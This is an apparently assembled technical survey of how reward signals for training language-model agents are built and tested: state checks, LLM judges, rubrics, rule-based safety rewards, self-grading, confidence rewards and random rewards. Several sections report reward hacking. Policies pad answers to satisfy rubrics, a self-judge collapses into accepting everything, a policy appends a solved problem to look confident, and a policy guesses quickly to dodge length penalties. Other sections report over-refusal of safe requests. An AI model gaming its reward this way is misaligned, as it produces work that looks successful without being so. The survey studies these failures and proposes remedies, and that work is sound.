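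In rebuilt versions of the test tasks, the screenshot judge accepted 71.8% of the best agent's runs, while the code gave the full reward to 49.0%. In one run, the judge missed that the agent had booked a ride with the wrong intermediate stops. Some of the gap may come from faulty code, because the team kept the 17% of generated environments that failed their automatic tests.

Surprisingly, this generous judge trained an agent almost as well as the code reward did. This may be because GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, and the judge mostly ranked runs in the same order as the code. Three quarters of the runs it rejected had a code reward of 0.6 or less, and over three quarters of those it accepted had more than 0.8.

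### Whether the final state is enough

PhoneWorld and GUI-Genesis accept any route that leads to the right state. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvFactory*, argue that neither the final state nor a reference route can settle by itself whether an agent used its tools correctly. Their reward combines the two:

R = α · R(route) + (1 − α) · R(state) − γ · P(length)

R(route) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's tool calls match a stored sequence. R(state) measures whether the final database matches the stored one. P(length) is a penalty for needlessly long sequences, and γ sets its weight.

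In the order example, the stored route might look up order 1042, cancel it and refund it. An agent that first lists all the customer's orders reaches the same state by another valid route. If the route score is 0.6, the state score is 1 and α = 0.5, the agent earns 0.8 before the length penalty, losing 0.2 for a harmless difference. EnvFactory reduces such losses by marking arguments whose values don't matter, such as the maximum number of search results, so that the comparison can exclude them.

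Scoring the route is most clearly useful when the task is only to look something up. If a customer asks when order 1042 will arrive, the database should stay unchanged, so any agent that changes nothing reaches the correct final state. A reward based on state alone is the same whether the agent looks up the right order or the wrong one. The route score differs between the two, although with α = 0.5 an agent that makes no calls would still earn half a point if a state match counts as 1.

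PhoneWorld checks the reply to such questions, so it needs no stored route. This accepts every way of finding the answer, but it works only for questions with a short, definite answer. It also doesn't detect harmful steps along the way, which EnvFactory's route score partly does. For example, an agent might cancel order 1043 by mistake and then restore it. The final state would be correct, but the other customer may already have received an email about the cancellation.

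To choose α, Xu and colleagues trained with five values and compared the results on BFCL. A mixture of state and route worked better than the state alone (α = 0) or the route alone (α = 1), and accuracy peaked at 41.4% with α = 0.5. This supports using a mixture on their tasks, which include many lookups, but it is weaker evidence for tasks that mainly change data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the stored routes, so part of the benefit may come from imitating a stronger model rather than from judging success more accurately.

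Comparing the full final state is the better way to score a task such as the refund, because it accepts every valid route and catches unwanted changes that last until the end. Adding a score for the route will probably penalise some correct runs.

### A language model's verdict on top of the code

Agent World Model also compares two copies of a database, but a language model judges the result. For each task, a Python function queries the copies from before and after the run and returns the changed records, the expected outcome and other evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5 reads this evidence and the record of the agent's actions, then chooses one of four verdicts. The reward is 1 for "completed", 0.1 for "partially completed", and 0 for "agent error" or "environment error". A badly formed tool call ends the run immediately with a reward of −1.

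Wang and colleagues added the judge because rigid code fails when the application has faults. Their applications had many, since GPT-5 had written both the applications and the checks. When GPT-5.1 reviewed 100 of the applications, it found at least one bug in 74. During training, about 4% of runs hit an environment error.

Two of their cases show what the action record and the database query each contribute. In one, an agent tried to create a routine, but the database did not change, so a check that expected a new row would have failed the run. The record of the agent's actions showed that the request had succeeded without requiring a change, and the judge marked it as completed. In the other case, an error message led the agent to create a duplicate of an event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeded, so the record alone looked fine. The database query showed that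 the real event had not changed, and the judge rejected the run.

The team then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with the judge alone, the code alone, and both together. The figures are scores on BFCL, τ²-bench (a successor to τ-bench) and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers.

| Model and benchmark | Judge alone | Code alone | Judge with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, BFCL | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
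| 4B, τ²-bench | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
| 4B, MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| 8B, BFCL | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 8B, τ²-bench | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 8B, MCP-Universe | 10.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 |
| 14B, BFCL | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 14B, τ²-bench | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |
| 14B, MCP-Universe | 10.6 | 8.4 | 12.3 |

Combining the code and the judge was best or tied for best every time. Wang and colleagues write that the judge alone was the weakest of the three, but the judge beat the code alone in six of the nine comparisons. The code may have done poorly partly because it gave rewards of only 0 or 1, while the combined version also gave 0.1 for partial success.

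Liu and colleagues take the opposite view and present it as an advantage that PhoneWorld doesn't use judges. Cao and colleagues likewise regard a judge as a source of noise. But their evidence doesn't contradict the table, because their judge saw only screenshots, whereas GPT-5 also received the results of the database queries.

A judge can still weaken a sound check. The order function returns 0 whenever another customer's order has changed, whatever the agent writes, but a judge might accept the change or miss it. A judge's verdicts can also vary when it scores the same run more than once. When each of 100 runs was judged five times, GPT-5.1 contradicted its own majority verdict at least once on 9.2% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 18.0%, and the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 23.7%. These rates don't measure accuracy, since a judge can give the same wrong verdict every time.

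The results therefore support using a judge to correct generated checks in faulty applications. They don't show that a judge would improve a carefully written function in an application that works. A developer could limit the judge to cases where the code reports an error or an ambiguous result, and let the code's rejection stand when the code finds a forbidden change.

### Gains on outside benchmarks

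All four teams tested their models on applications that they had not used for training. For EnvFactory and Agent World Model, the table gives the 8-billion-parameter results, and the starting point is the original Qwen3-8B. For GUI-Genesis, the starting point is the agent after fine-tuning on static screenshots but before reinforcement learning. For PhoneWorld, it is an agent with the same amount of reinforcement learning in real apps alone.

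| System and model | Practice environments | Outside test | Start | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneWorld, 4B agent | Suite of 34 apps, mixed equally with real apps | 150 tasks on real phones | 40.7 | 45.3 |
| | | AndroidWorld | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| GUI-Genesis, Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 969, one task each | 149 tasks in live WeChat mini-apps | 36.9 | 42.3 |
| EnvFactory, Qwen3-8B | 85, with 2,575 conversations | BFCL, multi-turn part | 41.3 | 49.0 |
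| | | MCP-Atlas | 5.2 | 13.8 |
| | | τ²-bench | 32.3 | 33.7 |
| Agent World Model, Qwen3-8B | 526, with 3,315 tasks | BFCL, overall | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| | | MCP-Universe | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| | | τ²-bench | 26.4 | 33.5 |

PhoneWorld's gain on real phones was seven more tasks out of 150. The gain came from tasks within a single app or mini-app, while success on tasks that span two apps fell from 20% to 18%. Liu and colleagues also used the verifiers to select successful runs for a model to imitate. When they replaced 10,000 of 36,000 training steps from AndroidWorld with such runs, the score on AndroidWorld rose from 56.9% to 71.6%. A state check can therefore be useful even without reinforcement learning.

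EnvFactory's models imitated 1,622 example conversations before reinforcement learning on 953 others. The 8B model's BFCL score rose from 41.3 to 46.5 after imitation and to 49.0 after reinforcement learning, so imitation accounts for about two thirds of the gain. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage still raised the BFCL score, but lowered the τ²-bench score from 32.3 to 29.1.

More varied practice environments helped in every system. Agent World Model's 4B model became much worse after training on only 10 environments, improved with 100 and improved further with 526. EnvFactory's gains shrank as its collection grew from 50 environments to 75 and then 85, perhaps because the later ones resembled those already there.

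The largest gains in the table are also the hardest to interpret. When Xu and colleagues tested Agent World Model's released 8B model in their own set-up, it scored 28.4 on τ²-bench, below the untrained Qwen3-8B's 32.3. On the single-turn part of BFCL, the trained model scored 84.8 and the untrained model 84.3. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the untrained model had scored only about 60 on similar single-turn categories, but every model had to use its tools through a special two-step interface that the trained model had practised with. Much of the BFCL improvement in those tests therefore probably came from learning the interface.

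## Rewards for tasks with no answer key

When a parent asks an assistant what to do about a baby's fever, no stored answer, test suite or database row can show whether the reply is good. Developers have tried two other kinds of reward. For the first, a language model checks the reply against a list of written criteria, and a formula turns its verdicts into a reward. The second is a statistic computed from the policy's own outputs, such as how often they agree.

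### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

A chat model should refuse to write malware but should answer a question about how to kill a Python process. A model trained on preference labels can learn this distinction badly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators who favoured replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which does not help people in other countries.

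The OpenAI team instead broke the desired behaviour into propositions, which are yes/no statements about a reply, such as "contains a short apology", "states an inability to comply" or "contains judgmental language". Rules then define which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. A brief refusal without judgmental language is ideal for the malware request and unacceptable for the Python question.

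A grader, which is a language model trained only to be helpful, reads the prompt, the reply and one proposition. Its probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" give a number φᵢ between 0 and 1. The program also multiplies the relevant probabilities to estimate how likely the reply is to be ideal, less good or unacceptable, and uses these estimates as further features. The total reward is

R(total) = R(helpfulness) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

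R(helpfulness) comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. To find the weights wᵢ, the team had a model write four replies of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, for example an ideal refusal, two clumsy ones and one with forbidden content. For a better reply a and a worse reply b, the fitting procedure minimises

max(0, 1 + R(b) − R(a))

This loss is zero only if the better reply scores at least 1 point higher than the worse one. If an ideal refusal scores 2.0 and a judgmental one 1.6, the loss is 0.6, and the procedure shifts the weights to widen the gap. There are only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

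Mu and colleagues then trained a policy with PPO on the total reward. They compared it with a policy trained on helpfulness data alone and with one whose reward model was also trained on human safety labels. Researchers on the team rated the replies without knowing which model produced them.

| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
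| Human safety labels added | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 here combines the two percentages. The policy trained on rules was slightly less safe than the one trained on human labels, but its F1 was higher because it refused far fewer safe requests. The test had only 70 prompts that called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, an automatic check found no forbidden content in 69.3% of replies after helpfulness training, 99.8% after training on human safety labels and 96.0% after training with rule-based rewards.

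Part of the human-label baseline's weakness came from how the team collected the labels. In an earlier version, only a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as useful replies, and the baseline refused every safe request in the test. The team added the missing refusals and retrained before making the comparison in the table. A rule that penalises refusing a safe request does not depend on how many of these examples the data contains.

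The method reduces the need for human labels but doesn't eliminate it. Researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions, and the helpfulness score still depends on preference labels. When the team removed that score for the safety prompts and left only the rules, the policy refused slightly more safe requests.

### From a rubric to a number

OpenAI's propositions apply to a whole policy on safety, whereas a rubric usually belongs to a single prompt. Each criterion has a weight wᵢ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. A judge model returns sᵢ = 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, use this formula:

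reward = Σ wᵢsᵢ / (sum of the positive weights), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Suppose the rubric for the fever question gives +5 for explaining when to seek urgent care, +3 for asking the baby's age and −4 for recommending aspirin. A reply that explains when to seek urgent care but also recommends aspirin gets a reward of (5 − 4)/(5 + 3) = 0.125.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) instead give credit for each fault avoided and divide the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values.

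| What the reply does | Divided by positive weights | Credit for faults avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Explains urgent care, asks the age | 1 | 1 |
| Explains urgent care, recommends aspirin | 0.125 | 0.417 |
| None of the three | 0 | 0.333 |
| Only recommends aspirin | 0 (−0.5 before the limit) | 0 |

For any one prompt, the second score is the first one shifted and rescaled. GRPO removes both changes when it normalises a group, so the advantages are identical unless the lower limit applies. It applies only in the last row, where it raises −0.5 to 0. Under the first formula, a reply that only recommends aspirin therefore gets the same score as one that says nothing useful.

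### Rubrics compared with other rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether using a rubric works better than asking a judge for a score out of ten. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and tested it on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
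|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Model-written rubrics were about as useful as human-written ones, provided that the model had a reference answer to work from. In all three rubric runs, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single score. This approach involves less explicit computation than the weighted sum, but it did better overall across the paper's main tests. Gunjal and colleagues describe the weighted sum as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

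*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) directly compares checklists with reward models trained on preferences. For each of 130,000 instructions from real users, a 72-billion-parameter model read answers of varying quality and listed the ways an answer could fail. The same model then scored new answers on each item from 0 to 100, and 25 such scores were averaged. For items like "contains the letter R at least three times", a generated program also returned 0 or 100, and its result was averaged with the model's score. If the model wrongly gives 90 and the program gives 0, the item still earns 45, so the exact check only partly corrects the model's mistake.

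The team used the totals to choose the better of two answers and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs with DPO. On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, while two leading reward models raised it to 82.0 and 83.5. On IFEval, the average rose from 77.3 to 78.6 with checklists and fell to 76.0 with either reward model. Checklists improved scores on all five benchmarks, but one of the reward models beat them by a large margin on AlpacaEval, so the results don't fully support the paper's title.

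In early runs, some models wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. So the team added an item to every checklist requiring the reply to address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material.

### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

When rubric scores are combined in a weighted sum, a reply can make up for a serious omission with points on other criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect in medicine. Training Qwen3-4B on weighted rubrics raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether a reply gets the main decision right. Replies also became about four times as long. The trained model's reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that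 the advice to see a doctor not be buried in text.

The incentive was visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming one more specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A reply earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", does not apply. If the +5 and +3 criteria of the fever example formed one group, a reply that met only one of them would earn nothing from that group. ProRubric scored 35.0 on the detailed criteria and 36.8 on the physicians' separate ones. Both scores are higher than the weighted sum's, but the second is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

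Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on weighted sums. They preferred the trained model for writing and dialogue, so the damage depends on the subject. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal even when a strong judge supplied the training reward. Their policy's answers became more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

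### Soft-SVeRL and judges that grade themselves

In most of these studies, a language model grades both the training and test outputs, so readers can't tell how much of a gain is real. *Soft-SVeRL* avoids this problem by training on a judge's verdicts and testing on IFEval, where programs check whether an output followed the instructions. The training reward is the share of checklist items that the judge accepts. If a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", an output that meets two of these requirements earns 2/3.

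Breaking a prompt into checklist items can reduce the variance of the reward. A single yes/no verdict has a variance of up to 0.25, while the average of K verdicts with independent errors has a variance of at most 1/(4K), or 0.05 for five items. The drawback is that incomplete answers get partial credit. Checklists should therefore help most when the judge is noisy, and the results are consistent with this. With a 20-billion-parameter judge, training on checklists raised the IFEval score of the 7-billion-parameter Command R7B from 73.9 to 84.2, compared with 80.8 for a single verdict on the whole answer. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, the checklist gave 85.0 and the single verdict 85.6. Using the exact rules as the reward gave 88.9.

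Checklist quality mattered as much as judge quality. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, the policy scored 75.1 with checklists from the starting model, 82.4 with checklists from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9 with the prompt's true constraints.

*Soft-SVeRL* is a variant in which the policy judges its own outputs. The reward can rise because the outputs improve or because the judge becomes more lenient, and both changes come from updating the same parameters. Without safeguards, the model drifted towards accepting everything, which the researchers call always-yes collapse, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9 to 55.1 in 400 steps. They stabilised it by training the judge on labelled verdicts, adding examples from the current policy, taking several votes per item, and penalising "yes" verdicts on answers that failed overall. The best version reached 77.0 after 100 steps, a modest gain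 that depends on having correct labels for some verdicts.

Ye and colleagues had much better results from self-grading. They trained Qwen3-32B on its own grades of its medical answers, based on physicians' criteria, and its score on the hardest part of HealthBench rose from 14.7% to 50.0%. When a frozen copy of the starting model was the judge instead, the score reached 44.6%. GPT-4.1 graded the test in each case. The model was larger than Command R7B, the task was different and physicians had written the criteria, but neither team tested which of these differences prevented a collapse. The answers also became less concise and readable, a weakness that a coverage score tends to miss.

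### Where computation becomes AI judgement

A program can check whether an output has three bullet points, but not whether a reply states an emergency referral clearly. When a language model decides that question, the reward is still an exact weighted sum, but it is calculated from AI judgements that vary with the judge. In tests by Mahmoud and colleagues, candidate judges agreed with a panel of stronger models on 62% to 93% of medical criteria.

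*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) averages all the marks a judge could give, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely mark. If a judge gives a probability of 0.6 to a mark of 15 and 0.4 to a mark of 16, the score is 15.4. The average still reflects the judge's errors, but it breaks ties between similar answers, which ordinary judges produced in 27% of comparisons on a set of programming tasks. As a GRPO reward for mathematics, it made training about 1.1 times as sample-efficient.

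These methods use human data in different ways. Only OpenAI's uses preference labels in the reward, by adding a reward model trained on them. Ye and colleagues base the reward on physicians' criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues derive most of their rubrics from reference answers.

### Majority vote

Rewards from the policy's own outputs need no judge and no criteria. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample many outputs for a question and treat the most common final answer as if it were the reference answer:

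r(yᵢ) = 1 if the answer in yᵢ is the most common one, otherwise 0

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in this way on the unlabelled questions of AIME 2024 and tested it on the same questions. Its success rate with one attempt more than tripled, a gain of about 211%.

The method works when the right answer is already the most common one. Suppose 2 of 16 outputs are correct, 4 share a wrong answer, and the other 10 each give a different wrong answer. The vote selects the shared wrong answer. The 10 other wrong outputs still correctly earn 0, but GRPO gives the 4 outputs that share the mistake an advantage of +1.73 and the rest, including the 2 correct ones, −0.58. If this continues, all 16 outputs end in the same mistake. Every advantage is then 0, and the training log shows a perfect reward of 1 even though every answer is wrong.

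The vote also requires short answers that a program can extract and compare. *Soft-SVeRL* notes that there is no evidence yet that the vote works for open-ended tasks, where two good replies may have no sentence in common.

### Confidence and low entropy

Confidence can serve as a reward without any comparison of answers. Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, uses a measure called self-certainty. For an output of n tokens and a vocabulary V, it is the average divergence of the model's next-token distribution pₜ from the uniform distribution U:

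self-certainty = (1/n) Σ KL( U ‖ pₜ )

A related reward is the negative of the entropy averaged over positions, where the entropy at position t is −Σ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v), summed over the tokens v in the vocabulary. The table gives both measures for a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Next-token probabilities | Entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
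| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.17 | 2.08 |

Both rewards rise as the model becomes more confident in its next token, whether or not that token is right. Qwen2.5-3B models that Zhao and colleagues trained with Intuitor still roughly matched those trained using GRPO with answer checking on mathematics tests, and did better on programming, which was not in the training data. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* that rewarding low entropy alone improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about as much as training on 60,000 labelled examples.

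The formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty explains both the gains and the risk. If the reward is the log-probability of an output under the starting model and β is 1, training squares each output's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. Training raises it to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. If the correct answer starts at 0.4, it falls to about 0.31, because the reward depends only on the starting model's probabilities, not on which answer is correct.

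The policy can also become more confident without becoming more decisive about the problem. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned after about 100 updates to append a problem it had already solved. The easy extra text raised the average confidence, and accuracy collapsed. Computing self-certainty with the current policy prevented this in their runs. Rewarding low entropy encourages repetition for a similar reason, as Yoon and colleagues saw when they rewarded the plausibility of answers directly.

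*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) concluded that rewards of this kind all sharpen the starting model's output distribution. Scores typically rose and then fell, and when they fell depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. A developer who uses one of these rewards therefore needs some correct labels to know when to stop training.

### The likelihood of a reference text

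VeriFree and RLPR still need a reference answer, but not a program or judge that decides whether another answer is equivalent to it. The policy writes its reasoning z, and the training program then computes how probable the policy finds the stored answer y* at that point. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe VeriFree in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, and Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe the other method in *RLPR*. The rewards are

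VeriFree: r = π(y* | x, z)

RLPR: r = (average token probability of y* after z) − (the same average without z), limited to the range from 0 to 1

Suppose the reference answer has three tokens, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. The last is low because the policy would have chosen a synonym. VeriFree multiplies the probabilities and gets 0.008, while RLPR averages them and gets 0.60. RLPR then subtracts the average the policy gets without any reasoning, so if that is 0.50, the reward is 0.10. The subtraction removes credit for answers that the policy could have guessed from the question alone.

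VeriFree matched or exceeded training with a verifier on tests of general knowledge and science, according to its developers. Yu and colleagues report that RLPR scored 7.6 points higher than VeriFree on TheoremQA and 7.5 points higher on Minerva. They also report that RLPR beat a method with a trained verifier model by an average of 1.6 points across seven benchmarks.

Judging from their formulas, these rewards seem to have several weaknesses. Reasoning that merely asserts the right answer can make the reference answer as likely as reasoning that derives it. Multiplying the token probabilities works poorly for long references. Forty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 1.5%, and one unexpected word can bring it close to zero. Averaging the probabilities avoids this, but it gives common words as much weight as the one word that makes an answer right or wrong.

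### Random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a rising score may be weak evidence that the reward is good. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several reward signals, including one that ignored the output and assigned 1 or 0 at random, and measured scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
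|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The same spurious rewards did little for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse.

A random reward is unrelated to the output, so its average policy gradient should be zero. Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops upward pushes once a token's probability ratio exceeds 1.2, and downward pushes once it is below 0.8. A token that already has a probability of 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11, but it can reach the lower one. Clipping therefore cancels some of the downward pushes on that token and none of the upward ones. Over many updates, random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.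 When the team removed clipping, the reliable gain disappeared.

Strengthening existing behavior happens to help Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and its solutions with code are more accurate than those without it. The share of solutions with code rose from 65% to more than 90% during training. Llama and OLMo models do not share this useful behavior.

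Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It did so for none of the problems published after its release. The team then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data. Correct rewards improved the model's performance on these problems, but random or wrong rewards did not.

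Later work supports a role for memory but doesn't settle the question. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that training on spurious rewards made Qwen models better at predicting answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions, as expected if they were recalling solutions. The researchers traced the recall to particular layers and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting them. But *Exploration v.s. Exploitation* (December 2025) argues that spurious rewards can also help on uncontaminated problems. Habit and memory may both contribute, since clipping would strengthen a memorised solution just as it strengthens a habit of writing code.

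### What a new reward has to beat

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raises its MATH-500 score by more than 21 points, so a new reward that gains 25 points beats a random one by less than 4. Even rewarding correct answers gained only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. The right baseline for such an experiment is therefore the same model trained for equally long on a random reward, rather than the untrained model.

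The BLEU reward of Chang and colleagues passes this test, since random rewards gave their Qwen model only about a tenth of the gain. *Soft-SVeRL* reports a similar control for Command R7B. When a frozen copy of the starting model was the judge, the IFEval score after training was 73.8, almost the same as before, so the gains with better judges did not come from training alone.

A control has to cover each test separately. The *Soft-SVeRL* runs used no mathematics problems, but training with the 120-billion-parameter judge raised the MATH-500 score by 2.6 points, and training with the exact rules raised it by 0.2. The exact rules were the more accurate reward for following instructions but gave the smaller gain in mathematics. Without a random-reward run, it is hard to know how much of either gain the reward caused.

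Random rewards can fail on one model and succeed on another, so a convincing experiment also needs models from at least two families and problems written after their training data was collected. Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so the closest equivalent to new problems is a set of criteria that the training reward never used. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical answers became worse, but only such criteria and judges without a rubric detected the decline.

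## How reward functions are designed, generated and tested

Many training runs sum several reward signals, such as an answer check, a format rule and a length penalty. The sum can fail even when every signal works, because a policy may get a higher total by scoring worse on one signal and better on another.

### Choosing terms and thresholds

A designer first decides what a program can check, such as the final answer, the tags around it and the number of tokens. A program can't directly check whether a model understands multiplication. The designer then sets thresholds and assigns points to them. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad, 2026) uses a typical hand-written set of rewards for GSM8K word problems. An exact answer earns 3 points, an answer within 10% of the right one earns 0.9, and one within 20%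 earns 0.5. Other wrong answers lose 1.5 points, and a missing answer loses 2.5. In the earlier ticket example, where the right answer is 168, outputs ending in 168, 158, 148 and 182 would earn 3, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. These tiers give GRPO different rewards to compare when no output is right. But 182 is the price of 13 tickets, and it is hard to see why that mistake should earn more than the one that led to 148.

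Two other functions in the same set score the tags that mark the reasoning and the solution. A correct answer with all its tags scores 8 points in total, a wrong answer with all its tags scores 3.5, and a correct answer with no tags scores −6.5. Formatting therefore accounts for up to 10 points and correctness for 4.5. This weighting may be reasonable at the start of training, since the program can't read an answer without its tags, but few designers would choose it knowingly.

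### A sum that pays for giving up

Suppose a designer wants correct, well-formatted and short answers, and writes

r = 1 · [correct] + 0.2 · [well formatted] − 0.001 · (number of tokens)

Each bracket is 1 or 0, as in the burger example. A correct, well-formatted answer of 1,050 tokens scores 1 + 0.2 − 1.05 = 0.15, while a wrong, well-formatted answer of 10 tokens scores 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. A policy therefore gets a higher reward by guessing immediately on any problem that takes about a thousand tokens to solve.

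The usual repair is a gate, which applies the length term only to correct answers. With these weights the gate isn't enough, because the long correct answer still earns 0.15 and the quick guess now earns 0.20. The length charge also needs a cap, here 0.5:

r = 0.2 · [well formatted] + [correct] · (1 − min(0.001 · tokens, 0.5))

| Well-formatted output | Plain sum | Gate only | Cap only | Gate and cap |
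|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correct, 1,050 tokens | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, 10 tokens | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Wrong, 800 tokens | −0.60 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.20 |

The cap alone puts the first two rows above the last two, but it fails on hard problems. If all four outputs in a group are wrong and have 10, 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, the capped sum gives the 10-token guess an advantage of +1.70, and the policy learns to give short guesses instead of working through the problem. With the gate, all four outputs receive 0.20 and every advantage is 0. With both the cap and the gate, any correct answer receives at least 0.5 and no wrong answer receives more than 0.2, whatever its length or format.

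*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) keeps the length penalty at zero in the first phase of training and then introduces it gradually. By then the policy presumably produces some correct answers that can be shortened.

The weights in a reward function usually come from trial and error. EnvFactory trained with five values of its mixing weight and kept the best one, while OpenAI fit the weights of its rule-based rewards to graded examples.

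### Normalising each reward separately

When GRPO normalises a sum of rewards, different combinations of rewards can get the same advantage, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains. *GDPO* (2026) instead normalises each reward within the group, adds the results, and then rescales them over the whole batch. The table shows an example with four outputs, where correctness and format are worth 1 point each, and stops before the batch rescaling.

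| Output | Correct | Well formatted | Advantage from the sum | Sum of separate advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The plain sum gives the only correct answer the same score as two wrong answers with well-formed tags. Normalising each reward separately gives the correct answer a higher score, because fewer answers in this group are correct than well formatted. In a tool-calling task, training with GDPO achieved higher format and correctness rewards than training with GRPO.

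Normalising each reward separately also cancels any weights the designer applied beforehand, because dividing by the standard deviation removes each reward's scale. A developer who wants format to count for less has to apply the weight after normalising, as the knowledge-graph project does with its schedule for the length penalty.

### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

A sparse reward is given only when the task is done, while a dense one also scores the steps along the way. If a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each right half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds and earns a sparse reward. Dense rewards help with this, but the agent may learn to collect them without finishing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 learning experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles. If a rider earns a bonus for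 each metre towards the goal and gets no penalty for moving away, it can earn the bonus again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the additional reward

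F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program with ten tests, Φ is the share of tests that currently pass, and γ is 1. If the agent simply earns 0.1 each time a test goes from failing to passing, it can break and repair the same test five times and collect 0.5. The potential rule also subtracts 0.1 for each breakage, so the five cycles earn nothing.

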